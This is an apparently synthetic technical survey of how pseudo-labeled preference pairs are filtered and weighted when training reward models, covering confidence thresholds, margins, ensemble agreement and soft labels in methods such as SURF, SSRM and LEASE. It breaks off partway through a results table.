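# Choosing and weighting pseudo-labeled preference pairs: confidence thresholds, margins, ensemble agreement and soft labels

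## Pseudo-labeled comparisons and the choices a selection rule makes

A reward model gives a numerical score to a piece of behavior, such as a chatbot's answer or a second or two of a robot's movement. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers or two short clips. Training adjusts the model until it tends to give the preferred item the higher score. The scores then serve as the reward for training a second model, the policy, which produces the behavior. Human comparisons are expensive, so researchers also let a reward model compare new pairs and then train on the results, which are called pseudo-labels. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, so anyone who trains on them has to decide which ones to keep and how much weight to give each.

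The wider procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Many early applications did not involve language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Each experiment with real human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and learned scores replaced human judgment for the rest.

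### From comparisons to scores

Most of this work turns scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Take a preference pair, meaning two responses to one prompt or two segments of robot behavior, and call the difference between their scores the margin, Δ. The probability that a person prefers the first item is then

P(first preferred) = σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

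Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the chance that one player beats another is estimated from the difference in their ratings. For a robot, the score of a segment is the sum of the scores of its steps.

Training fits the scores by minimizing −log σ(score of the preferred item − score of the rejected item), averaged over the labeled pairs. A pair's loss is about 0.05 if the preferred item scores 3 higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores 3 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to, and not treat its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

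The raw score is arbitrary, because adding a constant to both scores for a prompt doesn't change the margin. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on the first prompt, and 1 and 0 on the second. Both pairs are ranked correctly, but the rejected answer to the first prompt outscores the preferred answer to the second by 99 points. This is a serious problem for methods that pseudo-label single responses by a score cutoff, as *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) does. *PerSPL*, which also labels single responses, adds a penalty that draws the average score of each labeled pair toward zero. Rules that work on pairs don't need this penalty, because the constant cancels when the scores are subtracted.

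Bradley–Terry also makes assumptions about preferences, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, they come from a single scalar, their probability depends only on the difference in reward, and they are independent across pairs. Real preferences often violate these assumptions, but pseudo-labels pass them on to the next model regardless of how raters would have labeled the pairs. For example, a model that gives each response one score can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, even on questions where a group of people would.

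### Why let a reward model label its own training data

The simplest reason to use pseudo-labels is that labeled comparisons are scarce, while unlabeled ones are easy to produce. In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots whose past experience is already stored in a memory buffer, so they can form new unlabeled pairs without collecting more data. They draw ten times as many unlabeled pairs as labeled ones, and say they stopped there only to save training time. In *LEASE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) use only the first 100 comparisons from a set of 2,000 and generate more pairs with a learned simulator.

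Language models can produce unlabeled pairs just as easily, because one can always sample another answer. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) took about 700,000 labeled comparisons and hid the labels on all but a sixteenth of them to train a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They add that nobody can collect annotations for every domain where a reward model might be used. Labels are even scarcer when the preferences belong to one person. In one test by Xu and colleagues, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, each user in the training set supplied 25 labeled pairs and each new user supplied 12.

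A second reason is that the policy changes during training. As it improves, its behavior looks less and less like the early behavior whose comparisons trained the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting fresh human comparisons during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Pseudo-labels can partly replace these comparisons without more human labeling, because the unlabeled pairs can come from the current policy, as they do in the method of Liu and colleagues. But a pseudo-label only extends what the reward model has already learned to behavior on which nobody has checked it, whereas a fresh human comparison adds new information about what people want.

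In outline, training begins on the human labels alone. The resulting model, the teacher, predicts a preference for each unlabeled pair. A selection rule turns each prediction into a training target or discards it, and a student then trains on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels. The teacher and student may be the same network. Park and colleagues label and train within a single gradient step, whereas He and colleagues work in rounds and make each round's student the next round's teacher. Xu and colleagues also work in rounds, but reinitialize the reward model before each one.

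### One loss for every rule

The rules in use look unlike one another, but a single formula covers them. Let Δ be the student's score for the first item minus its score for the second, and attach two numbers to every pair, a weight w and a target q. The loss is the sum over pairs of

w·[−q·log σ(Δ) − (1−q)·log σ(−Δ)].

The weight determines whether a pair counts, and how heavily. The target, q, is the probability that training should assign to the first item being better. With a hard label, q is 0 or 1, so one of the two terms vanishes, leaving the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. A soft label sets q between 0 and 1. Soft labels predate pseudo-labels in this field. When a rater called two clips equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the target evenly between them, and Park and colleagues and *PrefMoE* (2026), a robotics method, still write a tie as 0.5.

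The idea of expressing a selection rule as a weight comes from work on classification. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) writes pseudo-labeling as a weighted loss and treats a confidence threshold as a step function, with full weight above the threshold and none below it. In the table, p is the teacher's probability that the first item is better, confidence is the larger of p and 1−p, and the hard pseudo-label is 1 if p exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

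| Rule | Weight w | Target q |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | hard pseudo-label |
| Confidence threshold τ | 1 if confidence exceeds τ, otherwise 0 | hard pseudo-label |
| Ensemble agreement | 1 if the models' mean confidence is high and the standard deviation of their predictions is low, otherwise 0 | hard pseudo-label from the mean prediction |
| Soft targets | 1 for all or most pairs | p |
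| Label smoothing | 1 | 1−ε in place of 1, ε in place of 0 |

A developer can combine these approaches, for instance by smoothing the labels that pass a threshold. Flipping a doubtful label means replacing q with 1−q. Weights can also take values between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues give full weight to any example whose confidence is at or above the running average and reduce the weight along a bell curve below it.

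What w and q do to the student follows from the slope of the loss. The derivative of log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is 1 − σ(Δ), and the derivative of log σ(−Δ) is −σ(Δ). With w and q held fixed, the derivative of one pair's loss is therefore

w·[−q·(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − q)·σ(Δ)] = w·(σ(Δ) − q).

Gradient descent moves Δ against the gradient, at a rate proportional to the pair's weight w times the gap between the student's current probability σ(Δ) and the target q. For a pair taken alone, w sets how fast Δ moves and q sets where it stops. With a target of 0.95, Δ stops at 2.94. A hard label keeps Δ growing, ever more slowly, because σ(Δ) approaches 1 without reaching it. If a hard label is wrong, halving its weight only slows Δ's movement in the wrong direction. In a real network all pairs share the same parameters, so the weights also affect which pairs the student fits when their gradients conflict.

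The same expression shows why a model can learn so little from its own labels. If teacher and student are the same network scoring the same pair, a soft target q = p makes the gradient exactly zero. A hard label produces a gradient, but it only reinforces the model's existing preference, and it shrinks as the model's confidence grows, from 0.4 at a probability of 0.6 to 0.01 at 0.99. A strict threshold therefore keeps the pairs that currently change the model least. He and colleagues warn that training on all the pseudo-labels without selection would produce a model that performs no differently from the first.

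Practical methods partly avoid this by making the student differ from the teacher. Park and colleagues predict the label from the full clips, then train on randomly cropped versions of them. A fresh initialization, as in *PerSPL*, has a similar effect because the new network's predictions do not yet match the old one's labels. However, a larger gap between prediction and label also strengthens the pull of wrong labels. If the student gives the truly better item a probability of 0.9 and the pseudo-label favors the other, the pull is 0.9 in the wrong direction, ninety times that of a correct label to which the student already assigns 0.99.

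### Margins, calibration and coverage

Under Bradley–Terry, a threshold on confidence and a threshold on margin are the same rule. Count Δ from the side of the predicted winner, so that it is positive. Confidence is then σ(Δ), and solving σ(Δ) > τ for the margin gives

Δ > ln(τ / (1−τ)).

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds that correspond to τ.

| Threshold τ | Odds | Margin cutoff | Share of wrong labels right at the cutoff, if the model is calibrated |
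|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.1% |

Near 1, a small increase in the confidence threshold causes a large increase in the required margin. Raising the threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the margin by 2.31, nearly three times the increase from 0.8 to 0.9. Published methods use thresholds from across the table's range. He et al. use 0.8 for language models, and Park et al. use 0.99 or 0.999 for robots.

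The conversion holds only for the plain model. He et al. prompt a language model with both responses and read off the probability of the letter that labels the better one. Their system has no separate scores to subtract, so its margin is the log-odds of that probability. Christiano et al. assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which makes the predicted probability 0.9·σ(Δ) + 0.05. This stays below 0.95 however large the margin grows, so a threshold of 0.95 would discard every pair.

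The last column of the table depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs it labels with 80% confidence. Calibration is a property of a group of pairs, so it can't be checked on a single pair. To check it, one groups held-out pairs by predicted probability and plots each group's accuracy against its predicted probability; perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. If the model is calibrated, a confidence threshold of τ limits the average error among the kept pairs to at most 1−τ. If it isn't, high confidence may be misleading, and the threshold guarantees nothing about accuracy.

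Coverage is the share of unlabeled pairs that a selection rule keeps. Chen and colleagues define a more general version, the average weight over the unlabeled data, which they call quantity. They describe a trade-off between quantity and quality, the weighted share of pseudo-labels that are correct. In their toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes and four labeled points, a fixed high threshold discarded about 71% of the correct pseudo-labels. A method with adaptive thresholds used more of the data, but about 16% of the labels it used were wrong. Liu and colleagues note that strict selection also narrows the range of behavior in the training set, which can make the reward model less accurate.

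Some published percentages give the pseudo-labeled share of the training set rather than coverage, the share of unlabeled pairs that the rule selects. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, He and colleagues report a pseudo-labeled share of 43.5% in the first round, which is about 135,000 of 310,000 training pairs. Those pairs make up 26% of the roughly 525,000 unlabeled pairs. Coverage rises to about 44% in the second round.

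### Five invented pairs

To compare the rules on the same data, suppose three separately trained reward models each predict the probability that the first item of a pair is better. The five pairs below are invented to show distinct cases, so they don't indicate how common each case is in real data. The standard deviation is the population version, which divides by three, and the pseudo-label is the item that the mean probability favors.

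| Pair | Three predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Pseudo-label | Truly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.008 | first | first |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.184 | first | second |
| C | 0.62, 0.58, 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.033 | first | first |
| D | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.008 | first | second |
| E | 0.35, 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.082 | second | second |

With no selection, coverage is 100% and three of the five pseudo-labels (A, C and E) are correct. A is the easy case. For C, all three models have only weak confidence in the label. E has a confidence of 0.55, and one of the three models scores the wrong item higher. The labels for B and D are wrong. In B, two models are nearly certain and the third is less confident. In D, all three are nearly certain because they give higher scores to longer responses, and the longer response here is worse. D is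 therefore a systematic error, since it comes from a feature of the pair rather than chance.

An ensemble's confidence also depends on what one averages. Liu and colleagues average the models' probabilities, which gives B a confidence of 0.86. Christiano and colleagues average the models' normalized scores. Without that normalization, averaging B's three margins (4.60, 4.60 and 0.41) gives 3.20, or a confidence of 0.96. A threshold of 0.95 would therefore drop B if one averages probabilities, but keep it and train on its wrong label if one averages the unnormalized margins.

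## Keeping only the pairs with a large predicted margin

The simplest selection rule is a threshold τ on confidence, or equivalently on margin. The two best-known versions for preference data are the robotics method of Park and colleagues and the language-model method of He and colleagues. Both clearly outperformed training on the original labels alone. Neither paper compares the cutoff with keeping every pair, so support for the cutoff itself comes from reasoning and later experiments.

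### The case for discarding doubtful pairs

Discarding a pair gives it zero weight and leaves the student unchanged, whereas training on a wrong label moves the student in the wrong direction. Suppose a calibrated teacher labels 100 pairs at 60% confidence, and the student starts out scoring the two items in each pair equally. Every label then pulls with the same strength, 0.5. The 40 wrong labels cancel 40 of the 60 right ones, leaving a net pull of 20 × 0.5 = 10 toward the truth. At 95% confidence, 100 pairs give a net pull of 45. This calculation favors the low-confidence pairs because it treats their errors as random. If the errors share a feature such as length, the student can learn that feature.

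A missing label, by contrast, is easy to replace. If only one pair in ten clears the threshold, a developer can draw ten times as many pairs. When labels are scarcest, with a total budget below 1,000 comparisons, Park and colleagues draw a hundred unlabeled pairs for every labeled one.

Errors can also compound, because in many methods the student model trained in one round labels the data for the next. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) treat this as a main difficulty of self-training. Their reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons before choosing the better response. They run it several times on each pair, take the majority vote, and discard the label if its probability falls below a set value.

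Another argument for requiring a large margin applies even when the label is right. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which trains small language models to transcribe documents, requires a minimum score gap between the two transcriptions in a pair. It argues that when the two are nearly equal, the update favoring one and the update disfavoring the other become similar and interfere. The required gap is 200 points if the better transcription scores at least 900, and 400 points if it scores between 800 and 900.

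The last argument, entropy minimization, concerns what hard labels do to the pairs that survive. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For a predicted probability p it is

H = −p·ln p − (1−p)·ln(1−p),

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed in 2004 that a classifier should lower its entropy on unlabeled examples. The usual justification is that examples of one class tend to cluster together, so a classifier that wavers over many unlabeled examples has probably drawn its boundary through the middle of a cluster. Park and colleagues describe training on hard pseudo-labels as a form of this, since it makes the reward model more decisive about unlabeled pairs.

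Training on hard labels differs from minimizing entropy in a way that favors a cutoff. If Δ is the margin in favor of the predicted winner, a hard label pushes the margin up with strength 1 − σ(Δ), while minimizing entropy pushes it up with strength Δ·σ(Δ)·(1 − σ(Δ)). At an exact tie, the entropy push is zero, but the hard label pushes with strength 0.5, the maximum when a model labels its own pairs. Training on every hard label therefore pushes hardest on the pairs where the model is least certain, and a cutoff removes those pairs.

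How confident a reward model should be about a pair depends on how much preferences vary. A confident, correct prediction is best when the true label never varies. But if 60% of people prefer the first answer, the model should predict 0.6, and pushing that prediction toward 1 makes the model worse even though it still ranks the pair correctly.

### Where the threshold came from

Confidence thresholds are older than preference-based reward models. Park and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Chuck Rosenberg, Martial Hebert and Henry Schneiderman, on training object detectors with their own detections, for the threshold rule. They take the labeling step from Dong-Hyun Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which labels each unlabeled example with a neural network's most probable class for it.

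*FixMatch* (Kihyuk Sohn and colleagues, 2020) combines pseudo-labels with consistency regularization, which trains a model to give similar predictions for altered versions of the same example. It uses a threshold of 0.95. Park and colleagues apply the same combination to preferences, using clips of robot behavior instead of images.

### Robot behavior: SURF

Park and colleagues build on PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm by Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore without feedback. It then trains a policy on a learned reward and rescores all stored experience each time the reward model changes. At intervals it requests labels for a few pairs. Park and colleagues choose the pairs on which the predictions of three reward models differ most. Their method, SURF, changes only how the reward model is trained.

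Each gradient step uses a batch of labeled pairs and four times as many unlabeled pairs, because the threshold will remove some of the unlabeled ones. The reward model adds up its scores over each 60-step clip and labels the clip with the higher total as preferred. The pair stays in the loss only if the model's probability for that clip exceeds τ, which is 0.999 for three of the tasks and 0.99 for the others. Even the 0.999 threshold requires the totals to differ by only 6.91, an average of 0.12 per step, when the score for a single step can range from −1 to 1.

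The method then crops both clips to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, and picks the two starting points separately. The lengths have to match because the model sums scores over time. Park and colleagues reason that such a small shift wouldn't change a person's preference, so the label from the full clips should still hold for the crops. They also crop the labeled pairs.

The total loss is the labeled loss plus λ times the pseudo-labeled loss, with λ = 1. When the reward model works from camera images, the pseudo-labels have less influence, because training uses one unlabeled pair per labeled pair and λ = 0.1 on every task but one.

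The main experiments cover six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark and three walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per task. The labels come from a scripted teacher, a program that looks up the true reward of both clips and always picks the clip with the higher one. A policy trained directly on the true reward serves as an upper bound.

Given the same number of queries, SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six Meta-world tasks and matched the upper bound on four. On Window Open, it did so with 400 queries. The PEBBLE paper reported needing 2,500 for comparable performance, about six times as many, but Park and colleagues quote that figure and did not rerun the experiment. Their comparison at equal numbers of queries is more reliable, and they describe a success rate near 100% on a manipulation task with a few hundred queries, against about 50% for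 PEBBLE. On the walking task, the advantage was largest with only 50 or 100 queries, as one would expect if pseudo-labels stand in for missing labels.

Cropping also helps PEBBLE without any pseudo-labels, so part of the improvement doesn't come from selection. Park and colleagues tested pseudo-labeling and cropping separately and together on the walking task with 100 queries. Each improved on PEBBLE, and the combination did best. They found the same pattern on Window Open and on a hammering task. These tests show that filtered pseudo-labels are better than none, but not what the filter adds, because the lowest threshold in the paper is 0.95.

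The scripted teacher also makes the setting unusually favorable to the method. The labels that train the first reward model contain no errors, and a single true reward determines every comparison, so there is always a correct answer for the model to be confident about. The paper has no experiments with human raters, who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

### Language models: SSRM

He and colleagues call their method semi-supervised reward modeling, or SSRM. They first train a language model on a small labeled set to pick the better of two responses, randomizing the order so that the model doesn't learn to favor a position. They then label the unlabeled pairs with this model and add those with a confidence of at least 0.8 to the labeled set, using hard labels.

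Each round trains for a single pass over this data, starting from the original checkpoint rather than the previous round's model. He and colleagues do this because language models tend to overfit when they train on the same data more than once. Each round also selects its pseudo-labels again, so a wrong label from the first round can change or drop out. If it does, restarting ensures that no trace of it remains in the new student's weights.

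They tested three models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The score is the average accuracy over four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. PairRM, the smallest model, was already a reward model, so it received no labels.

| Model | Labeled pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | With all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
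| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 175,000 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 43,750 | 68.8 | 79.0 | 82.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM, 0.4 billion | none | 58.0 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 70.1 | not reported |

Three rounds of self-training closed about 76% of the gap between partial and full labeling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. The better labels also improved a policy trained on them. He and colleagues used Gemma reward models from before and after self-training to label training data for another Gemma model. On the MT-Bench conversation test, judged by GPT-4, that model scored 1.41 without this training, 1.76 with labels from the earlier reward model, and 2.29 with labels from the later one.

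Self-training helps more when there are fewer human labels to start with. Llama already reaches 83.7 with a quarter of the labels and no pseudo-labels, so self-training from a sixteenth of them improves the score about as much as quadrupling the human labels. He and colleagues chose to start with a sixteenth because they expected little further gain from starting with a quarter.

The averages also hide uneven changes across categories. PairRM's average gain came entirely from Safety, where its accuracy rose from 39.8 to 88.9. Its other three categories together lost slightly, as Chat Hard fell from 53.3 to 43.0 even though Reasoning rose by 8 points. Gemma's Chat Hard score was flat over the three rounds. He and colleagues attribute Gemma's weakness there to a conflict within the benchmark, where the Chat category favors longer responses and Chat Hard favors simpler ones. If so, a model that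 favors longer responses would also favor them when labeling new pairs, and a confidence cutoff would not prevent this.

The threshold stayed at 0.8, but more pairs passed it as the models grew more confident. The pseudo-labeled share of Llama's training set rose from 54% to 85% and then 88%. Gemma's peaked at 56.9% in the second round and dipped to 56.5% in the third. PairRM's share was 100% in every round because it had no labeled pairs, but the number of pairs it trained on grew from 153,000 to 281,000. Llama kept about 8% of its unlabeled pairs in the first round and 47% in the third. A fixed cutoff thus filters out fewer pairs over time, partly because training on hard labels raises confidence whether or not the labels are correct.

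### Would training on every pseudo-label achieve nothing?

He and colleagues take their justification for the cutoff from *Semi-Supervised Learning*, a 2006 textbook edited by Olivier Chapelle, Bernhard Schölkopf and Alexander Zien. A model that trains on all of its own labels can fit them without changing which response it prefers in any pair, in which case its accuracy stays the same. Dropping the doubtful pairs lets the student decide them differently.

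Suppose the teacher labels 100 pairs, 60 confidently with 95% accuracy and 40 doubtfully with 60% accuracy. A student that reproduces every label gets 57 + 24 = 81 right. If a student trained only on the 60 confident pairs reproduces those labels and decides the other 40 with 75% accuracy, it gets 57 + 30 = 87 right. The improvement comes entirely from the discarded pairs, so it depends on whether what the student learns from the confident pairs also applies to the doubtful ones.

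The argument applies to a student that fits its training labels perfectly. The students in He et al. restart from the original checkpoint and train on each pair once, so they needn't reproduce the teacher's decisions and could average out some of its random errors even without a filter. The results show that this form of self-training works, but the paper reports no unfiltered run and no run at a threshold other than 0.8, so we can't tell how much the filter contributes.

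### Later comparisons with and without the filter

In 2025 and 2026, developers often apply a minimum gap one step later, when they choose pairs for training the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Another model usually scores the candidate responses, and the developer pairs high-scoring responses with low-scoring ones.

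*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) drops pairs in which the two responses differ too little in safety. It also drops pairs in which the preferred response is unsafe, which a margin can't show because it measures only the difference between the responses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies the cutoff in its original form to pseudo-labels from the model's own predictions. It excludes from one part of its loss any pair whose probability falls between 1−τ and τ.

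The most direct test of this filter comes from image generation. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) generates several images per prompt, which form six pairs, and scores each image with a reward model. Training on only the pair with the largest margin gave the best results, followed by training on all six pairs, then on only the pair with the smallest margin. This supports the filter, although keeping one pair per prompt also changes the amount of training data.

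*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) finds that small margins also train language models poorly, but that the largest margin isn't the best choice. It measures how far each response's reward is from the average for that prompt, in standard deviations. Pairing a response two deviations above the average with one a single deviation above gave Llama 3 a length-adjusted win rate of 34.63% against a reference model. Pairs with larger gaps did significantly better, and the best choice in most cases paired a response two deviations above the average with one two deviations below. These pairs beat the simpler method of pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest, which always gives the largest margin available. No kind of pair made the model worse than it was before DPO. This suggests that small-margin pairs are weak training data but don't do the damage that the case for a cutoff assumes.

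The required size of the gap is less clear. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, had GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 6 and varied the minimum difference in rating between the two responses in a pair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over three rounds of DPO and measured its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o.

| Minimum rating gap | Pairs kept | Average rating of the rejected response | Win rate |
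|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

The strictest setting kept about 1% as many pairs as the loosest and did no worse. This could mean that data can be discarded freely, or that a stricter margin adds nothing once ties are gone. Ratings are whole numbers, so even a minimum gap of 1 excludes ties. Each setting was run only once, so the differences of up to 2.4 points may be noise. Tsai and colleagues did not test training without filtering, but they note that Rosset and colleagues, who proposed the training method in 2024, compared training with and without it and found filtering beneficial.

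These experiments favor large margins more than self-training would. When a reward model trains on its own labels, the pairs it is most confident about change it least. In Tsai and colleagues' setup, the scores come from GPT-4o, and the student's own margin is zero for every pair at the first update of each round, so a pair with a rating gap of 5 gets the same weight in that update as a pair with a gap of 1. A cutoff in that setting leaves fewer pairs to train on, but it doesn't favor pairs that the student has already learned.

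Two studies of reward models come closer to the original question. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, improve the policy with the current reward model, then label the new policy's response to each prompt as better than the old one's. They remove a pair only if the reward model scores the old response higher by at least one standard deviation of the old responses' scores. They report that this filter improves both the reward model and the policy. They keep the small-margin pairs, including those where the reward model slightly disagrees with the label, because they argue that mild noise prevents overfitting. Their result therefore supports removing probable errors but is not evidence for removing near-ties.

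In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model trained on the original preference data scored 72.5 after five rounds, compared with 76.8 with filtered data and 82.0 with filtered data and corrected labels. That filtering used human guidance. When the same data was filtered using only the best reward model and a language model, the score was 73.4, less than a point above no filtering. Most of the benefit seems to have come from information the models didn't already have, which a cutoff on a model's own confidence can't supply.

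Pseudo-labels can also lower accuracy despite a cutoff. Xu and colleagues, who label single responses, convert each score into a probability fitted to the user's own labeled comparisons. They label a response as good if this probability exceeds τ and as bad if it falls below 1−τ, and discard the rest. Their τ is 0.6, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the dataset. With a penalty that centers the scores, the pseudo-labels raised accuracy for users in the training set by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Without the penalty, they lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points with the same thresholds. Methods that label pairs don't have this problem, so these numbers don't apply to them, but their confidence thresholds can still fail if the scores are poor.

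### The cutoff on the five invented pairs

A threshold of 0.8 on mean confidence keeps example pairs A (0.97), B (0.86) and D (0.98) and drops C (0.62) and E (0.55). Two of the three kept labels are wrong and both dropped labels are correct, so the threshold raises the share of wrong labels from 40% across all five pairs to 67%.

A stricter threshold fixes only part of the problem. At 0.9, B drops out because the third model's lower confidence pulls the mean down. D remains because all three models share a bias toward length and are slightly more confident about D than about the correctly labeled A. At 0.975, D is the only pair left, so any threshold high enough to remove it also removes every correct label.

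## Keeping only the pairs on which several reward models agree

A confidence cutoff can fail on behavior unlike anything in the training data, because a reward model may still assign its own answer a probability close to 1. To address this, the developer trains several reward models separately on the same comparisons and keeps a pair only if their predictions are close. The labeled data push the models toward the same answer on familiar pairs, but on unfamiliar pairs the predictions should scatter because they depend more on each model's random starting weights and the order of its training data.

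Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this scatter in language models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the models with 770 million parameters were almost equally accurate, averaging 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 39% of the time. Their rankings diverged further after reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

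Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. As they trained a policy against the average score of five reward models, the variance among the scores almost tripled. Both results suggest that disagreement can reveal unfamiliar behavior, but they don't show that agreement means the label is right.

### Asking a person or keeping the label

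How a developer uses pairs on which the reward models disagree depends on whether people are available to label more pairs. If they are, the pairs with the most disagreement are good ones to ask about, because the existing labels leave the preferred response unclear. Park and colleagues choose their queries this way. If nobody is available, the developer drops these pairs, because their pseudo-labels are the least reliable, and keeps the pairs on which the models agree.

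When all the models make the same error on a pair, a method that queries people only where the models disagree loses a chance to correct it. Pseudo-labeling the pair does more damage because it adds the error to the training set. If a developer uses agreement to decide both which pairs people skip and which pairs to pseudo-label, no person sees the pair and the student trains on the wrong label.

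Early results with language models were discouraging, even for choosing queries. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving got negative results from reward-model ensembles in 2022, and suspected that the members were too similar because they shared one pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) says that the same work improved calibration considerably, but that this was only weakly related to performance on summarization.

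### LEASE: two thresholds and a learned simulator

Liu and colleagues use agreement to filter pseudo-labels in LEASE, a robotics method first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. LEASE learns from a fixed set of recorded behavior, without letting the robot act during training. It first trains three small reward models on 100 labeled comparisons. It also trains an ensemble of dynamics models on the recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. The current policy then acts inside this learned simulator to produce new pairs of segments.

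LEASE keeps a pair when the three reward models' mean confidence is high and the standard deviation of their predictions is low. Liu and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.85 for walking and running tasks and 0.95 for tasks with a simulated robot hand. The limit on the standard deviation is 0.05 or 0.08, depending on the algorithm that trains the policy. The reward models then train on the human labels and the kept pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats as the policy changes.

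Because the three models train on the same pseudo-labels, their predictions should also move closer together over time. More pairs then fall within a fixed limit on disagreement, whether or not their labels are correct.

The experiments use D4RL, a benchmark of recorded robot data on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. CQL and IQL are algorithms for learning a policy from recordings. Each score below is an average over six datasets. People provided the comparisons for the movement tasks, and the true reward determined them for the hand tasks.

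| Algorithm and tasks | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels and filtered pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, movement | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| CQL, hand | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| IQL, movement | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| IQL, hand | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

The pseudo-labels improved all four averages, and in the first and last rows they made up for all or nearly all of the missing labels. However, about 69% of the total gain in the first row comes from one walking dataset, where the score rose from 77.7 to 98.6 with a standard deviation of 18.1 over three runs. In the third row, the pseudo-labels recovered only about a tenth of the drop in score. On one dataset in that row, 2,000 labels gave a score of 94.3, while 100 labels gave 56.0 without pseudo-labels and 55.9 with them. Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to the narrow range of behavior in the expert recordings, which also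 narrows the range of the generated pairs.

The 2,000-label scores come from an earlier project with different network settings. Liu and colleagues also ran that project's method with CQL and only 100 labels, and it averaged 62.8 on the movement tasks and 59.2 on the hand tasks. Compared with that result, the gain on the movement tasks is 1.6 points instead of 5.0. The benchmark is also a weak test of label quality, because scores on some tasks barely depend on the reward model. On one hopping dataset, the earlier method scored 56.6 with 100 labels and 55.6 with 1,000.

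### How much the filter adds

Unlike Park and colleagues or He and colleagues, Liu and colleagues compare their filter with keeping every pseudo-label. They ran both algorithms on four movement datasets, and the filtered version scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.7 points. In five of the eight, using every pseudo-label scored lower than using none. The reward model trained with unfiltered pseudo-labels also predicted a much narrower range of rewards and was less accurate than the model trained on the 100 labels alone. This suggests that discarding doubtful pairs can help, but the unfiltered runs drop both the agreement test and the confidence test, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

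A second experiment does separate them, using label accuracy on three expert datasets for the robot hand.

| Filter | Pen | Door | Hammer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 85.9% | 83.6% | 85.4% |
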